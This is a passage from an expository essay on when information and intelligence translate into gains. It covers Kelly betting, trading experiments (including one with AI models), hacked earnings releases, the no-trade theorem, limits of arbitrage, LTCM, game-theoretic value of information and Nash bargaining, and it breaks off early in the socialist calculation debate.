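The long-run growth rate of wealth is largest when the fraction bet, $f$, satisfies $p/(1+f)=(1-p)/(1-f)$, where $p$ is the probability of heads. This gives $f=2p-1$. With $p=0.6$, the player should bet 20 percent of current wealth on heads every time. Wealth then grows by about 0.029 doublings per toss, or one doubling every 34 tosses. John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs, published the rule in 1956.

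The table shows what happens to $25 over 300 tosses. The typical result assumes exactly 180 heads.

| Share of wealth bet on heads | Typical result | Average result |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | $2,280 | $9,500 |
| 20 percent | $10,500 | $3.2 million |
| 30 percent | $2,090 | $977 million |
| 40 percent | $12 | $266 billion |

A player who bets twice the Kelly amount typically loses money on a favorable coin. The enormous average winnings come from lucky runs that almost no player will ever have. Betting half the Kelly amount gives up only about a quarter of the growth. The Kelly rule suits someone who values every doubling of wealth equally, and most people are more cautious than that.

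Kelly was interested in the rule because of its connection with information. Suppose the coin is fair, but the player gets a private tip before each toss that is right 60 percent of the time. Each tip provides 0.029 bits of mutual information, and the player's wealth can grow at exactly that rate, 0.029 doublings per toss. Bits precisely measure the value of a tip to a player who bets at fair odds and wants the fastest growth, although they were a poor guide to the value of a survey in the oil field. The player only gets this growth by betting the right amount.

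Haghani and Dewey (2016), in *Rational Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, gave 61 people $25 each and half an hour to bet on a simulated coin. Most were students of economics or finance, or young professionals at finance firms. Players read in bold type that the coin had a 60 percent chance of landing heads. They could keep winnings up to $250 but learned of this limit only when a bet could take them to it.

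In Haghani and Dewey's simulations, someone who always bet between 10 and 20 percent of their money on heads had about a 95 percent chance of reaching the limit. Only 21 percent of the players reached it, and 28 percent went bust. Their average bet was 15 percent of their money, which is within that range, but they varied the size erratically. Eighteen bet everything on a single toss. Forty-one bet on tails at least once, and those who did so most often were more likely to do it after a run of heads, as if tails were due. The players knew the odds and had enough money, but they lacked a method for turning the odds into a bet. Only five had heard of the Kelly rule, and two of them still did badly.

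### The next day's newspaper

Nassim Taleb, a former trader who writes about risk, conjectured that an investor who got the news a day early would go bust within a year. Victor Haghani's investment firm, Elm Wealth, tested a version of this in November 2023. *When a Crystal Ball Isn’t Enough to Make You Rich* (2024) describes how the firm gave 118 young adults with training in finance $50 each to trade with, and showed them the front page of the *Wall Street Journal* a day in advance for 15 days between 2008 and 2022. Elm had blacked out the day's price moves. For a Wednesday paper, which reported Tuesday's events, the players could trade at Monday's closing prices, and the game closed out their positions at Tuesday's. They could bet on US stocks and 30-year government bonds to rise or fall, with up to 50 times their money in each.

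The players called the direction of the market correctly on 51.5 percent of about 2,000 trades and gained 3.2 percent on average. Forty-five percent of them lost money, and 16 percent went bust. The 3.2 percent figure overstates the average gain, because players who went bust owed money that Elm did not collect. The average gain falls to zero after subtracting those debts, which were up to a quarter of each player's stake.

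The players were right about bonds 56 percent of the time and about stocks only 48 percent, yet they traded stocks more often and with larger positions. They didn't bet more on the days they predicted correctly. On about 30 percent of the days they traded, their positions exceeded 20 times their money, so a move of less than 5 percent against them could have lost them all of it.

Elm also invited five senior traders from banks and hedge funds. They were right 63 percent of the time, and none went bust. They gained 130 percent on average, with a median of 60 percent. They passed up about a third of the trades and bet heavily on a few.

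Elm attributes their success mostly to the size of their bets, but its own calculations suggest that accuracy mattered at least as much. If the young players had made the same trades with fixed positions of six times their money in stocks and eight times in bonds, none would have gone bust, but their average gain would have been only 10 percent. Elm also tested a few simple rules for reading the front page, such as betting against bonds when the news pointed to a stronger economy or higher inflation. These rules were right 58 percent of the time for stocks and 64 percent for bonds, and with moderate positions they produced a gain of 140 percent. That figure is probably too optimistic, because such rules are easier to find once the results are known. Still, sensible bet sizes mainly kept players from going bust, and getting rich also required reading the news well.

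A few points of accuracy make a large difference to how quickly a bettor's money grows. Someone who makes even-money bets on a coin, each sized for the fastest long-run growth, needs about 1,540 bets to double their money if they are right 51.5 percent of the time, but about 20 if they are right 63 percent of the time.

Five traders are too few to say much about experts in general, and one of them, who ended with 5.6 times the starting money, accounts for much of the average. The traders also played unsupervised. The young players were gambling with somebody else's $50 and could take home no more than $100, so they may have been less careful than they would be with their own savings. Elm also has an interest in the result, since it manages investments and its founder has co-written a book about how much to bet.

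The blacked-out prices mattered most. Six people who played a free version online memorized the price moves, played again and grew their starting money more than 70,000-fold. Tomorrow's news is worth far less than tomorrow's prices because the market's reaction depends on what traders had expected, and a front page rarely reports those expectations.

Bell, Haghani and White (2026), in *Do AIs Make Good Traders, and Do They Make Good Traders Better?*, gave AI models the same front pages. The models could all explain the Kelly rule and apply it to a coin, but most of them bet far too much on the markets. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 55 percent of the time and earned an average of 8.3 percent a day, yet it ended with about half its money. Its daily returns had a standard deviation of 53 percent, and wealth grows at roughly the average return minus half the variance:

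$$0.083-\tfrac{1}{2}(0.533)^2\approx-0.06.$$

When the researchers told the model to read their book on bet sizes first, its accuracy hardly changed, but it made much smaller bets and gained 30 percent. Claude Opus 4.7, which was already making money, then bet so cautiously that its average gain fell from 234 to 37 percent. Newer models have since replaced these. Any model might also have partly memorized how markets moved on famous days before its training, but that wouldn't explain why the same model did much better with smaller bets.

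### Stolen earnings releases

Advance news about a single company should be more useful than a front page, because it bears directly on one share price. Between 2010 and 2015, hackers broke into the computers of newswires that publish corporate announcements. *Price Revelation from Insider Trading* (Akey, Grégoire and Martineau, 2019) explains that companies usually uploaded their earnings several hours before publication, which gave the hackers time to sell the figures to traders. On one day in 2013, a company uploaded its earnings only 36 minutes before release. Traders began betting against its shares 10 minutes after the upload and made $511,000, according to the SEC (2015), the US markets regulator. The SEC charged 32 people and put their total profits at more than $100 million.

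Even these traders were often wrong. *Knowing the Future Isn't That Helpful* (Levine, 2019), a column on the case, notes that the SEC alleged that some of them succeeded 77 percent of the time. At that rate, even-money bets of the best size would double a trader's money about every 4.5 bets, so they didn't need to be right every time.

Xie (2020), in *The signal quality of earnings announcements*, examined which announcements the traders chose. They traded on just over a thousand, roughly one in eleven of those they could have used. Only 31 percent of their choices were among the tenth of announcements with the largest price rises or the tenth with the largest falls, compared with the 20 percent that random choice would give. A company may report higher profits than expected but lower revenue, and it is hard to know which will matter more to investors. The traders seem to have understood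 this, since they preferred companies whose profits and revenue were both above or both below expectations, and avoided those on which analysts disagreed.

A second group of hackers traded both with and without secret information, which allows a rare comparison. The U.S. Attorney's Office's *Russian Businessman Sentenced to Nine Years in Prison* reports that between 2018 and 2020 the group turned about $9 million into a profit of nearly $100 million by trading on stolen earnings information. Over the same period it lost nearly $10 million on other trades. The two sets of trades may have differed in other ways, but the group had no great talent for trading without stolen information.

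The hackers' customers could choose among thousands of announcements and ignore any that looked unclear, whereas the players in Elm's game had 15 front pages. The customers also needed a market large enough to trade in without moving the price too much, and Xie finds that they preferred shares that were easy to buy and sell. Their trades still revealed part of what they knew. Akey and colleagues estimate that about 15 percent of an earnings surprise was already in the share price when the company published its earnings. Professional traders who had not seen the releases had begun trading in the same direction.

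### Who takes the other side?

The hackers' customers could only buy shares that somebody was willing to sell, and a seller who knew why they were buying would have refused. *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge* (Milgrom and Stokey, 1982) proves that if everybody reasons this way, private information can't lead to any trade.

Their theorem assumes that people have already made every trade that would benefit everyone involved, such as trades to spread risk. It also assumes that nobody likes risk for its own sake and that everybody agrees on how to interpret evidence, though they may start with different beliefs. Some of them then receive private news. Suppose everyone accepts a new trade, everyone knows this, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. They could then have agreed in advance to make this trade if the news turned out this way, and would all have expected to gain by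 it. But they had already made every trade of that kind, so the new one can't benefit anyone.

Milgrom and Stokey illustrate the reasoning with an example that is easier to follow as a bet on a harvest. Bob will pay Alice a dollar if the harvest is good, and Alice will pay Bob a dollar if it is bad. The crop is in one of five conditions, and neither can tell all five apart.

| Condition of the crop | Probability | Chance of a good harvest | Alice confuses it with | Bob confuses it with |
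|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 percent | 80 percent | 2 | – |
| 2 | 20 percent | 25 percent | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 10 percent | 50 percent | 4 | 2 |
| 4 | 20 percent | 75 percent | 3 | 5 |
| 5 | 25 percent | 20 percent | – | 4 |

Suppose the crop is in condition 3. Alice knows that the condition is 3 or 4, so she puts the chance of a good harvest at two thirds. Bob knows that it is 2 or 3, so he puts the chance of a bad harvest at two thirds. Each expects to gain by betting against the other, but they can't both be right.

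Now suppose each considers what the other would do. In condition 5, Alice would know the harvest was likely to be bad and would refuse. So if Bob can't tell 4 from 5 and Alice accepts, the crop must be in condition 4, where he would probably lose. Bob should therefore refuse whenever he sees 4 or 5. Alice can work this out, so she knows that if Bob accepts when she sees 3 or 4, the crop must be in condition 3, where the chances are even and she gains nothing on average. If she dislikes risk even slightly, she will refuse. Bob can reason about Alice in the same way.

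In real markets, people trade all the time. Theorists usually explain this with noise traders, who buy and sell for reasons other than good information about an asset's value. *Noise Traders* (Dow and Gorton, 2006) describes them as agents whose existence economists assumed to solve fundamental problems in financial theory. Some real traders do behave this way, because they need cash or are mistaken. People also disagree about what news means, which breaks another of the theorem's assumptions.

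Uneasy Money's *More on Arrow's Explanatory Gap and the Milgrom-Stokey Argument* (2021) objects that the Milgrom-Stokey theorem assumes every trader can calculate the equilibrium price, and so doesn't explain how prices form. The theorem is therefore more useful as a warning than as a description of a stock exchange. It shows that an offer to trade is evidence about an asset's value, so a trader who finds an apparent bargain should ask why the other person is selling.

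Grossman and Stiglitz (1980), in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets*, consider what happens when information costs money. If prices revealed everything informed traders knew, anybody could learn it for free by looking at the price, so nobody would pay for research. But if nobody did research, prices would reveal nothing and somebody could profit by starting, so neither situation can last.

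Prices must therefore reveal only part of what informed traders know. In Grossman and Stiglitz's model, the supply of an asset varies unpredictably. When its price is high, a trader who sees only the price can't tell whether others have received good news or there is just less of the asset for sale. As more people buy information, prices reveal more of it and each buyer gains less from having it. People stop buying it when the advantage only just covers the cost. In the version they solve exactly, this happens when

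$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(u\mid P)}{\operatorname{Var}(u\mid\theta)}=e^{2ac}.$$

Here $u$ is the asset's return, $P$ its price, $\theta$ the information for sale, $c$ the cost of that information and $a$ the trader's dislike of risk. The numerator is how uncertain a trader is about the return after seeing only the price, and the denominator is how uncertain a trader is after buying the information. If $ac$ is 0.05, the numerator is about 10.5 percent larger than the denominator. Adding noise doesn't change this ratio, because more people then buy information until prices are as informative as before.

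In this model, informed traders make more money than uninformed ones, but they are no better off after paying for their information. This explains much of why knowing more doesn't make people rich. To gain from information, a trader has to know something that other people can't find out as cheaply, and the hackers' customers managed this only by breaking the law. The model's traders are all alike, but one who could do the same research at half the cost, perhaps because of greater skill, would end up better off than the uninformed traders.

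### Right, but out of money

A trader who knows something nobody else knows may still not have enough money to profit from it. Suppose an asset is certain to be worth 100 in a year but sells for 80. A trader with 20 borrows 60 and buys one. If the trader can hold it for the year, the 20 becomes 40, ignoring interest. But if the price first falls to 60, the asset would sell for only as much as the trader owes, so the lender demands repayment. The trader has to sell and is left with nothing, despite being right about the asset. Anybody who still has money can now buy it for 60 and earn 67 percent.

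A trader who borrowed only 20 would have bought half of the asset, still had 10 after the fall, and ended the year with 30. Borrowing less protects a trader against a temporary loss but reduces the profit if no loss occurs.

Traders face other dangers besides borrowing. Shleifer and Vishny (1997), in *The Limits of Arbitrage*, point out that the people who understand a market usually trade with other people's money, so "brains and resources are separated". Arbitrage means buying something where it is cheap and selling the same thing, or something very similar, where it is expensive. Even a trader who buys a bond contract in London and sells a nearly identical one in Frankfurt must put down a deposit with each exchange, and must pay more if the gap between the prices widens before it closes. Textbooks leave this out when they describe arbitrage as needing no money and carrying no risk.

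Investors who don't understand a trade can't tell whether the manager lost money through bad luck or incompetence, so it may be reasonable for them to withdraw some of their funds. In one of Shleifer and Vishny's examples, scaled up here, an asset is worth 100 but other traders are too pessimistic about it. Fund managers who know its value have 20 to invest, and their buying keeps the price at 90. If the other traders become more pessimistic, the price falls to about 76. The managers lose 3 and their investors withdraw another 0.6, so the managers have to sell part of their holding, even though the return from buying has risen from 11 to 31 percent. If they could always restore their funds to 20, the price would fall only to 80.

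The managers run short of money because their investors can't see that the asset is worth 100. If they could, they would add money after the fall instead of taking it out. A brilliant newcomer may not have earned the trust that keeps investors from leaving. Shleifer and Vishny expect older funds with good reputations to earn more in the long run because their investors are slower to leave.

A trader with little money can sometimes profit from information by making it public. *How Constraining Are Limits to Arbitrage?* describes small investors who spend heavily on research into overvalued companies, bet against their shares, and then publish convincing evidence. Other investors sell and the price falls, so the small investors don't need enough money to move the price themselves or to wait for years. This works only if they can convince other investors, which is easier with proof of fraud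 than with a complicated argument about bond prices.

### Long-Term Capital Management

The best-known case of traders running out of money is the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management, which John Meriwether, a former head of bond trading at Salomon Brothers, founded in 1994. Haghani was a partner, as were Robert Merton and Myron Scholes, who shared the 1997 Nobel Prize in economics. The fund typically bought bonds that seemed slightly too cheap and sold similar ones that seemed slightly too expensive. The price gaps were tiny, so it borrowed heavily to make the trades worthwhile. In early 1998 it held about $25 of assets for every dollar of its own capital, so a net loss of 4 percent of those assets would have used up all its capital.

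In August 1998 Russia defaulted on some of its debt. Frightened investors around the world moved into the safest bonds, and the gaps that the fund expected to close grew wider. The fund lost about 44 percent of its capital that month. In early September, Meriwether told investors that the fund's opportunities were now exceptionally good and asked them for more money, but it couldn't raise enough. Later that month, 14 banks and securities firms put in about $3.6 billion for 90 percent of the fund, in a deal that the Federal Reserve Bank of New York helped organize.

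This looks much like Shleifer and Vishny's model, published the year before, except that most of the fund's investors couldn't withdraw their money quickly. The pressure came instead from the fund's lenders and trading partners, who demanded more collateral as its losses grew.

People still disagree about why the fund failed. Its defenders argue that its trades were sound, but that rivals with similar positions had to sell at the same time, and that others traded against it once they knew it was in trouble. The firms that rescued it later made a modest profit. Critics reply that the fund judged its risks from a few unusually calm years, so it didn't expect so many different trades to lose money together. It had also moved into areas its partners knew less well, such as bets on how much stock prices would fluctuate. The rescuers' profit doesn't prove the trades were sound, because the rescue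 itself and the Federal Reserve's interest-rate cuts that fall helped calm the markets.

But the fund was partly responsible for its shortage of capital. At the end of 1997 it returned about $2.7 billion to outside investors, leaving it with a little under $5 billion, and it did not reduce its positions to match. In 1998 it lost roughly $4.5 billion. If it had kept the money and held the same positions, it would still have had close to $3 billion after losses of that size.

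## When do other agents cancel the advantage of knowing or thinking more?

According to Good's theorem, a free observation never lowers the expected utility of an agent acting alone. When other agents are involved, they can change their plans once they realize what the agent knows, which can leave it worse off.

### Two drivers

In the game of Chicken, two drivers head toward each other, and each chooses whether to swerve or go straight. The first number in each cell is the first driver's payoff.

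| | Second driver swerves | Second driver goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| First driver swerves | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| First driver goes straight | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

If both drivers choose at the same moment and each swerves with probability one half, each gets an average of 2 whether it swerves (½ × 3 + ½ × 1) or goes straight (½ × 4 + ½ × 0). Neither driver can gain by changing only its own strategy, a situation game theorists call an equilibrium.

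Now suppose the second driver sees the first driver's move before choosing, and both know this. The second driver's best response is always to do the opposite. The first driver can work this out, so it goes straight and gets 4, while the second driver swerves and gets 1. The second driver would be better off if it could ignore what it sees, but once it sees the first driver going straight, swerving is better than crashing.

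If the second driver looks in secret, the first driver still swerves half the time. The second driver then gets 4 half the time and 1 the other half, or 2.5 on average. Looking in secret therefore raises the second driver's average payoff by 0.5, while looking openly lowers it by 1.

Chicken also has two equilibria in which one driver always goes straight and the other always swerves, so the size of the loss depends on what the drivers would otherwise have done. *Value of information in noncooperative games* (Bertschinger, Wolpert and colleagues, 2015) gives an example without this ambiguity, in which two manufacturers decide how much to produce. Suppose that production costs nothing and the price is 120 minus their total output. If they choose at the same time, each makes 40 units and earns 1,600. If the second sees the first's output before choosing, the first makes 60 units, and the second's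 best response is to make 30. The first then earns 1,800 and the second only 900. The second manufacturer would gain nothing by spying in secret, because it could already predict that the first would make 40.

### What the other driver suspects

Neyman (1991), in *The Positive Value of Information*, objects that this way of measuring the value of information compares two different games. When the second driver looks openly, the first driver also learns that the second can see. Neyman instead puts both situations inside one larger game and proves that if only one player's information improves, that player can't be worse off in equilibrium.

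For example, suppose that in a game of Chicken, the first driver knows the probability that the second driver can see, but not whether the second driver can see this time.

| Chance that the second driver can see | First driver | Second driver's payoff if it can see | Second driver's payoff if it can't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 25 percent | Swerves half the time | 2.5 | 2 |
| Above 25 percent | Always goes straight | 1 | 1 |

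The first row again uses the equilibrium in which the first driver chooses at random. In both rows, a second driver that can see does at least as well as one that can't, for the same reason as in Good's theorem. The first driver behaves the same way in either case, so the second driver can always ignore what it sees and lose nothing.

The threshold is 25 percent because going straight earns the first driver 3 more than swerving if the second driver can see, and at worst 1 less if the second driver can't. If $q$ is the chance that the second driver can see, going straight must be better once $3q>1-q$, which means $q>1/4$.

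Neyman is right that the observation itself does no harm. But an agent often can't improve its information without others finding out or at least suspecting it, so in practice the comparison between two games is the one that matters. Suspicion alone can hurt the agent. If the first driver thinks there is a 30 percent chance that the second can see, a second driver that sees nothing gets 1 instead of 2.

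### How common is the harm?

Bertschinger and colleagues prove that in almost every game, some small change gives a player more information and a lower payoff. They compare information with the weight of a shopping basket. A shopper can nearly always make the basket heavier but less valuable, for example by swapping a little cheese for a lot of potatoes. This is impossible only if each item adds value in exact proportion to its weight. Similarly, a signal has several error rates, and changing them can increase the number of bits it carries while lowering the player's payoff.

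This also applies to an agent on its own, so it is less alarming than it sounds. For a prospector with one drill, a survey providing 1 bit was worth less than one providing 0.64 bits. The changes that Bertschinger and colleagues consider may make a signal better in one respect and worse in another, so their proof doesn't show how often a pure improvement in information is harmful. If the only change is to remove noise, it can't hurt a lone agent, by Blackwell's theorem, but it can still hurt the second driver. Bertschinger and colleagues also ran computer experiments on a game in which the second player sees the first player's move through a noisy channel. A slightly better channel could help or hurt either player, depending on how noisy it was to begin with.

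The type of conflict matters too. In a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is always the other's loss, extra information never hurts a player who is the only one to receive it, even if the opponent knows the player has it. The player can keep using its old strategy, which guaranteed its old payoff whatever the opponent did.

Information that both players receive can still hurt one of them. Lehrer and Rosenberg (2003), in *What restrictions do Bayesian games impose on the value of information?*, give an example that can be retold as hide and seek. One player hides a dollar in box A or box B, and the other opens one box and keeps the dollar if it is there. Half the time, box B has a false bottom, and the seeker cannot find a dollar hidden there.

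| Who knows whether there is a false bottom | Seeker's average winnings |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 33 cents |
| Only the seeker | 50 cents |
| Only the hider | 25 cents |
| Both | 25 cents |

Knowing about the box is worth 17 cents to the seeker if the hider doesn't know about it, and nothing if the hider does. Telling both players leaves the seeker 8 cents worse off.

*Positive value of information in games* (Bassan, Gossner and colleagues, 2001) shows that every player benefits from more information if one outcome is best for all of them, as it might be for a team of rescuers. The risk that knowing more will hurt a player is greatest in games like Chicken, where the players' interests conflict but both want to avoid a crash.

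### A forecast that prevents insurance

Information can leave everybody worse off even when everybody receives it and nobody can use it against anybody else. Suppose that one of two farmers will harvest 100 and the other nothing, and neither knows which. They can agree to share the harvest, so that each is certain to get 50. But if a forecaster announces before they sign which farmer will have the harvest, that farmer will refuse to share.

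Each farmer's harvest still averages 50, but it is now a gamble between 100 and nothing. If a farmer values a harvest by its square root, this gamble is worth only as much as a certain harvest of 25, so each would give up as much as 25 to stop the announcement. A forecast that only one farmer receives can also prevent the agreement if the other knows that the first has it. Much as in the no-trade theorem, an informed farmer who still wants to share is probably the one with no harvest.

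The economist Jack Hirshleifer (1971), in *The Private and Social Value of Information*, showed that people who dislike risk would pay a well-informed outsider to stay silent until they had finished trading, because earlier news would stop them from insuring against the outcome. An announcement after they trade does no harm. An early forecast may still be worth having if it lets people produce more, for instance by planting a different crop, but they have to weigh this against the insurance they lose.

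Hirshleifer's main example shows how other people's knowledge can cancel the value of one's own. Everyone in a community will receive 200 units of corn next year if the weather is good and 80 if it is bad. People can trade claims to this corn in advance. A claim to one unit in a good year costs 0.3 units of corn today, and a claim to one unit in a bad year costs 0.5. If only one person learns that the weather will be good, they can sell their 80 bad-year claims, which they know are worthless, for 40 units and use these to buy 133 good-year claims, so they end up with 333 units next year instead of 200. But if everybody learns it, the bad-year claims lose all their value at once and everybody ends up with 200, the same as without the forecast.

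The gain from being the only one who knows something therefore comes entirely from other people, and a community can waste a lot of effort as its members try to learn things first. Hirshleifer applies this to inventors. Eli Whitney spent years trying and failing to enforce his patent on the cotton gin, but he was the first person to know that cotton and the land to grow it on were about to change in value, and he could have speculated on this. But an inventor with little money can place only small bets, and other events might have moved the prices the other way.

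### Playing a cleverer opponent to a draw

A weaker player can sometimes stop a more intelligent one from profiting. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. The first player wins a dollar from the second if the coins match and loses a dollar to the second if they differ. A player who chooses by tossing a fair coin breaks even on average against anyone, including an opponent who knows this method, because intelligence doesn't help predict a fair toss.

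John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every zero-sum game with two players and a finite number of strategies has a solution of this kind. There is a number $v$, called the value of the game, such that

$$\max_x\min_y u(x,y)=v=\min_y\max_x u(x,y),$$

where $x$ and $y$ are the players' strategies, which may involve choosing at random, and $u$ is the first player's average payoff. The first player can guarantee at least $v$, and the second can prevent the first from getting more. A player who uses such a minimax strategy puts a cap on what any opponent can win, however clever. The drawback is that a minimax player may also fail to take advantage of a weak opponent. Someone who tosses a coin breaks even against a fool who always shows heads.

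In complicated games, finding the minimax strategy is hard, so intelligence matters until somebody has found it and others can copy it. In 2007 the computer scientist Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues proved that perfect play by both sides in checkers leads to a draw. In 2015 Michael Bowling and colleagues computed a strategy for a two-player form of poker with fixed bet sizes. No opponent can expect to beat it by more than about a thousandth of the larger compulsory bet per hand. Anyone with a copy of these solutions can now hold a far more intelligent opponent to roughly a draw. Nobody has found such a solution for chess, and computers easily beat people at it.

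### A thousand states against a million

A player can randomize without memory by tossing a coin, but may have to use a fixed plan that an opponent could learn to predict. Ben-Porath (1991), in *Repeated Games with Finite Automata*, studies how much more complex the opponent has to be to exploit such a plan. Each player chooses a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states. The current state determines the machine's move, and that state and the opponent's move together determine the next state. A machine with one state can only repeat a single move, while a machine with 1,000 states can repeat any list of 1,000 moves.

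Suppose the simpler player in matching pennies tosses a coin 1,000 times, writes down the results, and builds a machine that repeats this list forever. The opponent's machine has a million states but was built without seeing the list. From any one starting state, the probability that it wins at least 60 percent of the next 1,000 rounds is at most $e^{-20}$, or about two in a billion. The machine has only a million states in which it could start a new pass through the list. The probability that any of them would let it win that often is therefore at most

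$$10^6\times e^{-20}\approx 0.002.$$

A machine with a thousand times as many states as its opponent almost certainly can't win 60 percent of the rounds, even if the game goes on forever. This is the idea behind Ben-Porath's main theorem. If the simpler machine has $n$ states and the more complex one has $m$, the advantage from extra complexity disappears as both grow, provided that $\ln m$ grows more slowly than $n$, so even $n^{100}$ states are not enough to keep the advantage as $n$ grows.

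A machine exponentially larger than its opponent can win. Ben-Porath describes one that first tests its opponent to identify it, then plays the best response. Neyman and Spencer (2008), in *Complexity and Effective Prediction*, find that in matching pennies a player needs about $2^k$ states to predict nearly every move of a machine with $k$ states. That is about a thousand states against a 10-state machine and about $10^{30}$ against a 100-state machine. These theorems describe what happens as the machines become very large, so the figures only indicate the scale. Accuracy does not jump suddenly at $2^k$ states, since a machine with $1.999^k$ states would still predict most of the moves.

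States are a form of memory, so they are closer to computing power than to intelligence. Ben-Porath also assumes that even the simpler player chooses its machine perfectly, which people often don't do. The theorems therefore show that a weaker player can protect itself with little memory, but not that it will. In the early 1950s, Claude Shannon built a machine at Bell Labs that had a tiny memory but usually beat people at matching pennies, because their choices followed patterns.

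The protection is also weaker when there are more than two players. Neyman shows in *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata* that several players can coordinate against a simpler one by following a shared list of moves that is too long for it to predict. Their machines need only somewhat more than $m\ln m$ states, where $m$ is the number of states in the simpler player's machine. A group can benefit from an advantage in complexity that would not help a single opponent.

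### When everybody thinks further ahead

More intelligence can also hurt everyone who has it. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each get 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other gets 0. If they play exactly 100 rounds, both should defect in the last one, since neither can be punished later. Nothing they do in round 99 can then affect round 100, so they should defect in round 99 too, and the same reasoning continues back to the first round. In equilibrium, each gets 1 per round instead of the 3 they would get by cooperating.

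Now suppose each player has to use a machine with fewer than 100 states. Each picks one that cooperates until the other defects, and then defects forever. While its opponent keeps cooperating, a machine this small can't count to 100, so it can't wait until the last round to defect. The latest it can first defect is round 99, which earns 4 and then 1, less than the 6 it would get by cooperating in both rounds. Neither player gains by switching machines, so both cooperate throughout and get 3 per round.

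Neyman proves that cooperation can survive in equilibrium even if the machines have far more states than there are rounds, and even if only one player's machine is limited. But if both machines are exponentially large in the number of rounds, constant defection is again the only equilibrium. Giving both players enough extra complexity can therefore cut their payoffs from 3 to 1. Real people often cooperate in experiments with games of this kind, but not necessarily because they can't count the rounds. They may care about each other, or hope that the other player does.

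### The advantage of having no choice

A limited player can exploit an unlimited one. In *Bounded Versus Unbounded Rationality*, Gilboa and Samet study repeated games between a finite automaton and a fully rational opponent. In a zero-sum game, the rational player can hold the automaton to its guaranteed minimum payoff. In other games, the automaton can sometimes "blackmail" the rational player. For example, if the automaton always goes straight in repeated Chicken, a rational opponent will learn this and swerve every time, giving the automaton 4 per round and the rational player 1.

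The economist Thomas Schelling explained this in his 1960 book *The Strategy of Conflict*, arguing that an agent's power over an opponent may depend on its power to bind itself. The strategist Herman Kahn gave the example of a driver in Chicken who throws the steering wheel out of the window. Because that driver can no longer swerve, the other must swerve or crash, so the first driver gets a payoff of 4. Losing an option never helps an agent acting alone, but it can help in a game if it changes what others do.

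Throwing out the steering wheel works only if the other driver sees it happen in time to swerve and hasn't thrown out its own. If both drivers do this, both get 0. Schelling also pointed out that threats don't work on somebody who can't receive them. If the second driver visibly puts on a blindfold, the first can no longer count on it to react, and the drivers are back in the original game, where each can get 2.

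*Ability and knowledge* (Gossner, 2010) shows why ignorance and a missing steering wheel have similar effects. A second driver that can't see the first driver's move has two strategies, swerving and going straight. If it can see the move, it has two more, copying the first driver and doing the opposite. More information always gives a player more strategies, and Gossner proves the converse, that any increase in a player's strategies is mathematically equivalent to some increase in its information. Openly seeing the first driver's move harms the second driver because it adds a strategy, doing the opposite, that the second driver can't credibly promise not to use.

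Better reasoning doesn't help the second driver, because it lets the first driver be more certain that the second will swerve. It would help if the second driver could commit itself to driving straight, but commitment often takes resources. A company can show that it means to stay in a market by building a factory that would be useless for anything else. A contract makes a promise credible only if a court will enforce it against the person who signed. An agent with no property to lose and no legal standing may struggle to make anyone believe its promises or threats, however intelligent it is.

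### Who can afford to walk away

Resources also determine what happens to an agent if it can't reach an agreement. John Nash proposed a solution to this kind of bargaining problem in 1950. Suppose two people can divide 100 between them if they agree on how. If they don't agree, the first gets $d_1$ and the second gets $d_2$. Provided that both value each unit of money equally, Nash's solution is the division $(x,\,100-x)$ that maximizes

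$$(x-d_1)(100-x-d_2).$$

The maximum is at $x=50+\tfrac{1}{2}(d_1-d_2)$. Each person gets what they would have had without a deal, plus half of whatever the deal adds.

| First person's alternative | Second person's alternative | Division |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50 to 50 |
| 40 | 0 | 70 to 30 |
| 40 | 40 | 50 to 50 |

The first person gains 20 from having an alternative worth 40, even though they never use it. If the second person also gets an alternative worth 40, that gain disappears.

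Nash derived his formula from four conditions. The deal must waste nothing, it must not depend on the units used to measure each person's utility, and it must stay the same if deals the two wouldn't have chosen become unavailable. The fourth condition is that people in identical positions must get identical results. This rules out any difference in bargaining skill, and Nash's 1950 paper describes the two bargainers as equally skilled. In 1953 he went further and argued that skill has no role among sufficiently rational people who know everything about each other's preferences, because it would be a talent for fooling the other side.

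Nash's solution assumes that both people are equally intelligent, so it can't show that resources matter more than intelligence in bargaining. A common extension drops this assumption by giving one person a share $\alpha$ of what the deal adds, instead of half. Suppose the other person has the alternative worth 40, so that a deal adds 60. A bargainer skilled enough to take 60 percent of this gets 36 instead of 30, but would have to take 83 percent to get half of the 100. However, a larger $\alpha$ could come from patience or reputation as easily as from skill.

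Poverty can weaken a bargainer even when both sides would get nothing without a deal. Suppose a poor person and a rich person are dividing 100 units of money. The poor person's utility is the square root of the amount they receive, because the first few units matter most to them, while the rich person values every unit equally. Nash's solution maximizes $\sqrt{x}\,(100-x)$, where $x$ is the poor person's share, so the poor person gets about 33 units and the rich person about 67. The poor person settles for less because they have more to fear from ending up with nothing.

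The division of 70 to 30 also depends on when the alternative is available. In 1982 Ariel Rubinstein analyzed bargaining as a series of offers and counteroffers, in which both sides lose by waiting. If they are equally patient and can make offers quickly, they split the 100 almost evenly. In this model, a side that could leave for good and take 40 elsewhere gains nothing from that option, because its threat to give up 50 for 40 isn't credible. An alternative worth 60 would force the other side to offer 60. An income of 40 that stops when the dispute ends does lead to a split of 70 to 30, because the side receiving it loses less by waiting. A strike fund can therefore help a union win higher wages even if none of its members has another job to go to.

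## Could one very intelligent planner replace many people with local knowledge?

Bargains and markets coordinate people who know different things. A central planner could try to coordinate them instead by collecting what everybody knows, working out the best use of every resource, and telling people what to do. Economists have argued for a century about whether this could work, in the socialist calculation debate. Much of the disagreement is about which the planner would lack, the computing power to work out a plan or the information to put into it.

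### From Mises to Lange's computer

The Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises began the debate in 1920. Suppose a government can run a railway through a mountain or around it, and the two routes use different amounts of steel, labor and machinery. To compare them, the government needs a common unit, which market prices provide. But Mises argued that if the state owns all the steel mills and machines, nobody buys or sells them, so they have no genuine prices.

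Oskar Lange, a Polish economist, replied in 1936 that planners could set the prices themselves. They would start with a guess, then raise the prices of goods in shortage and lower the prices of goods in surplus until supply matched demand, much as in a market.

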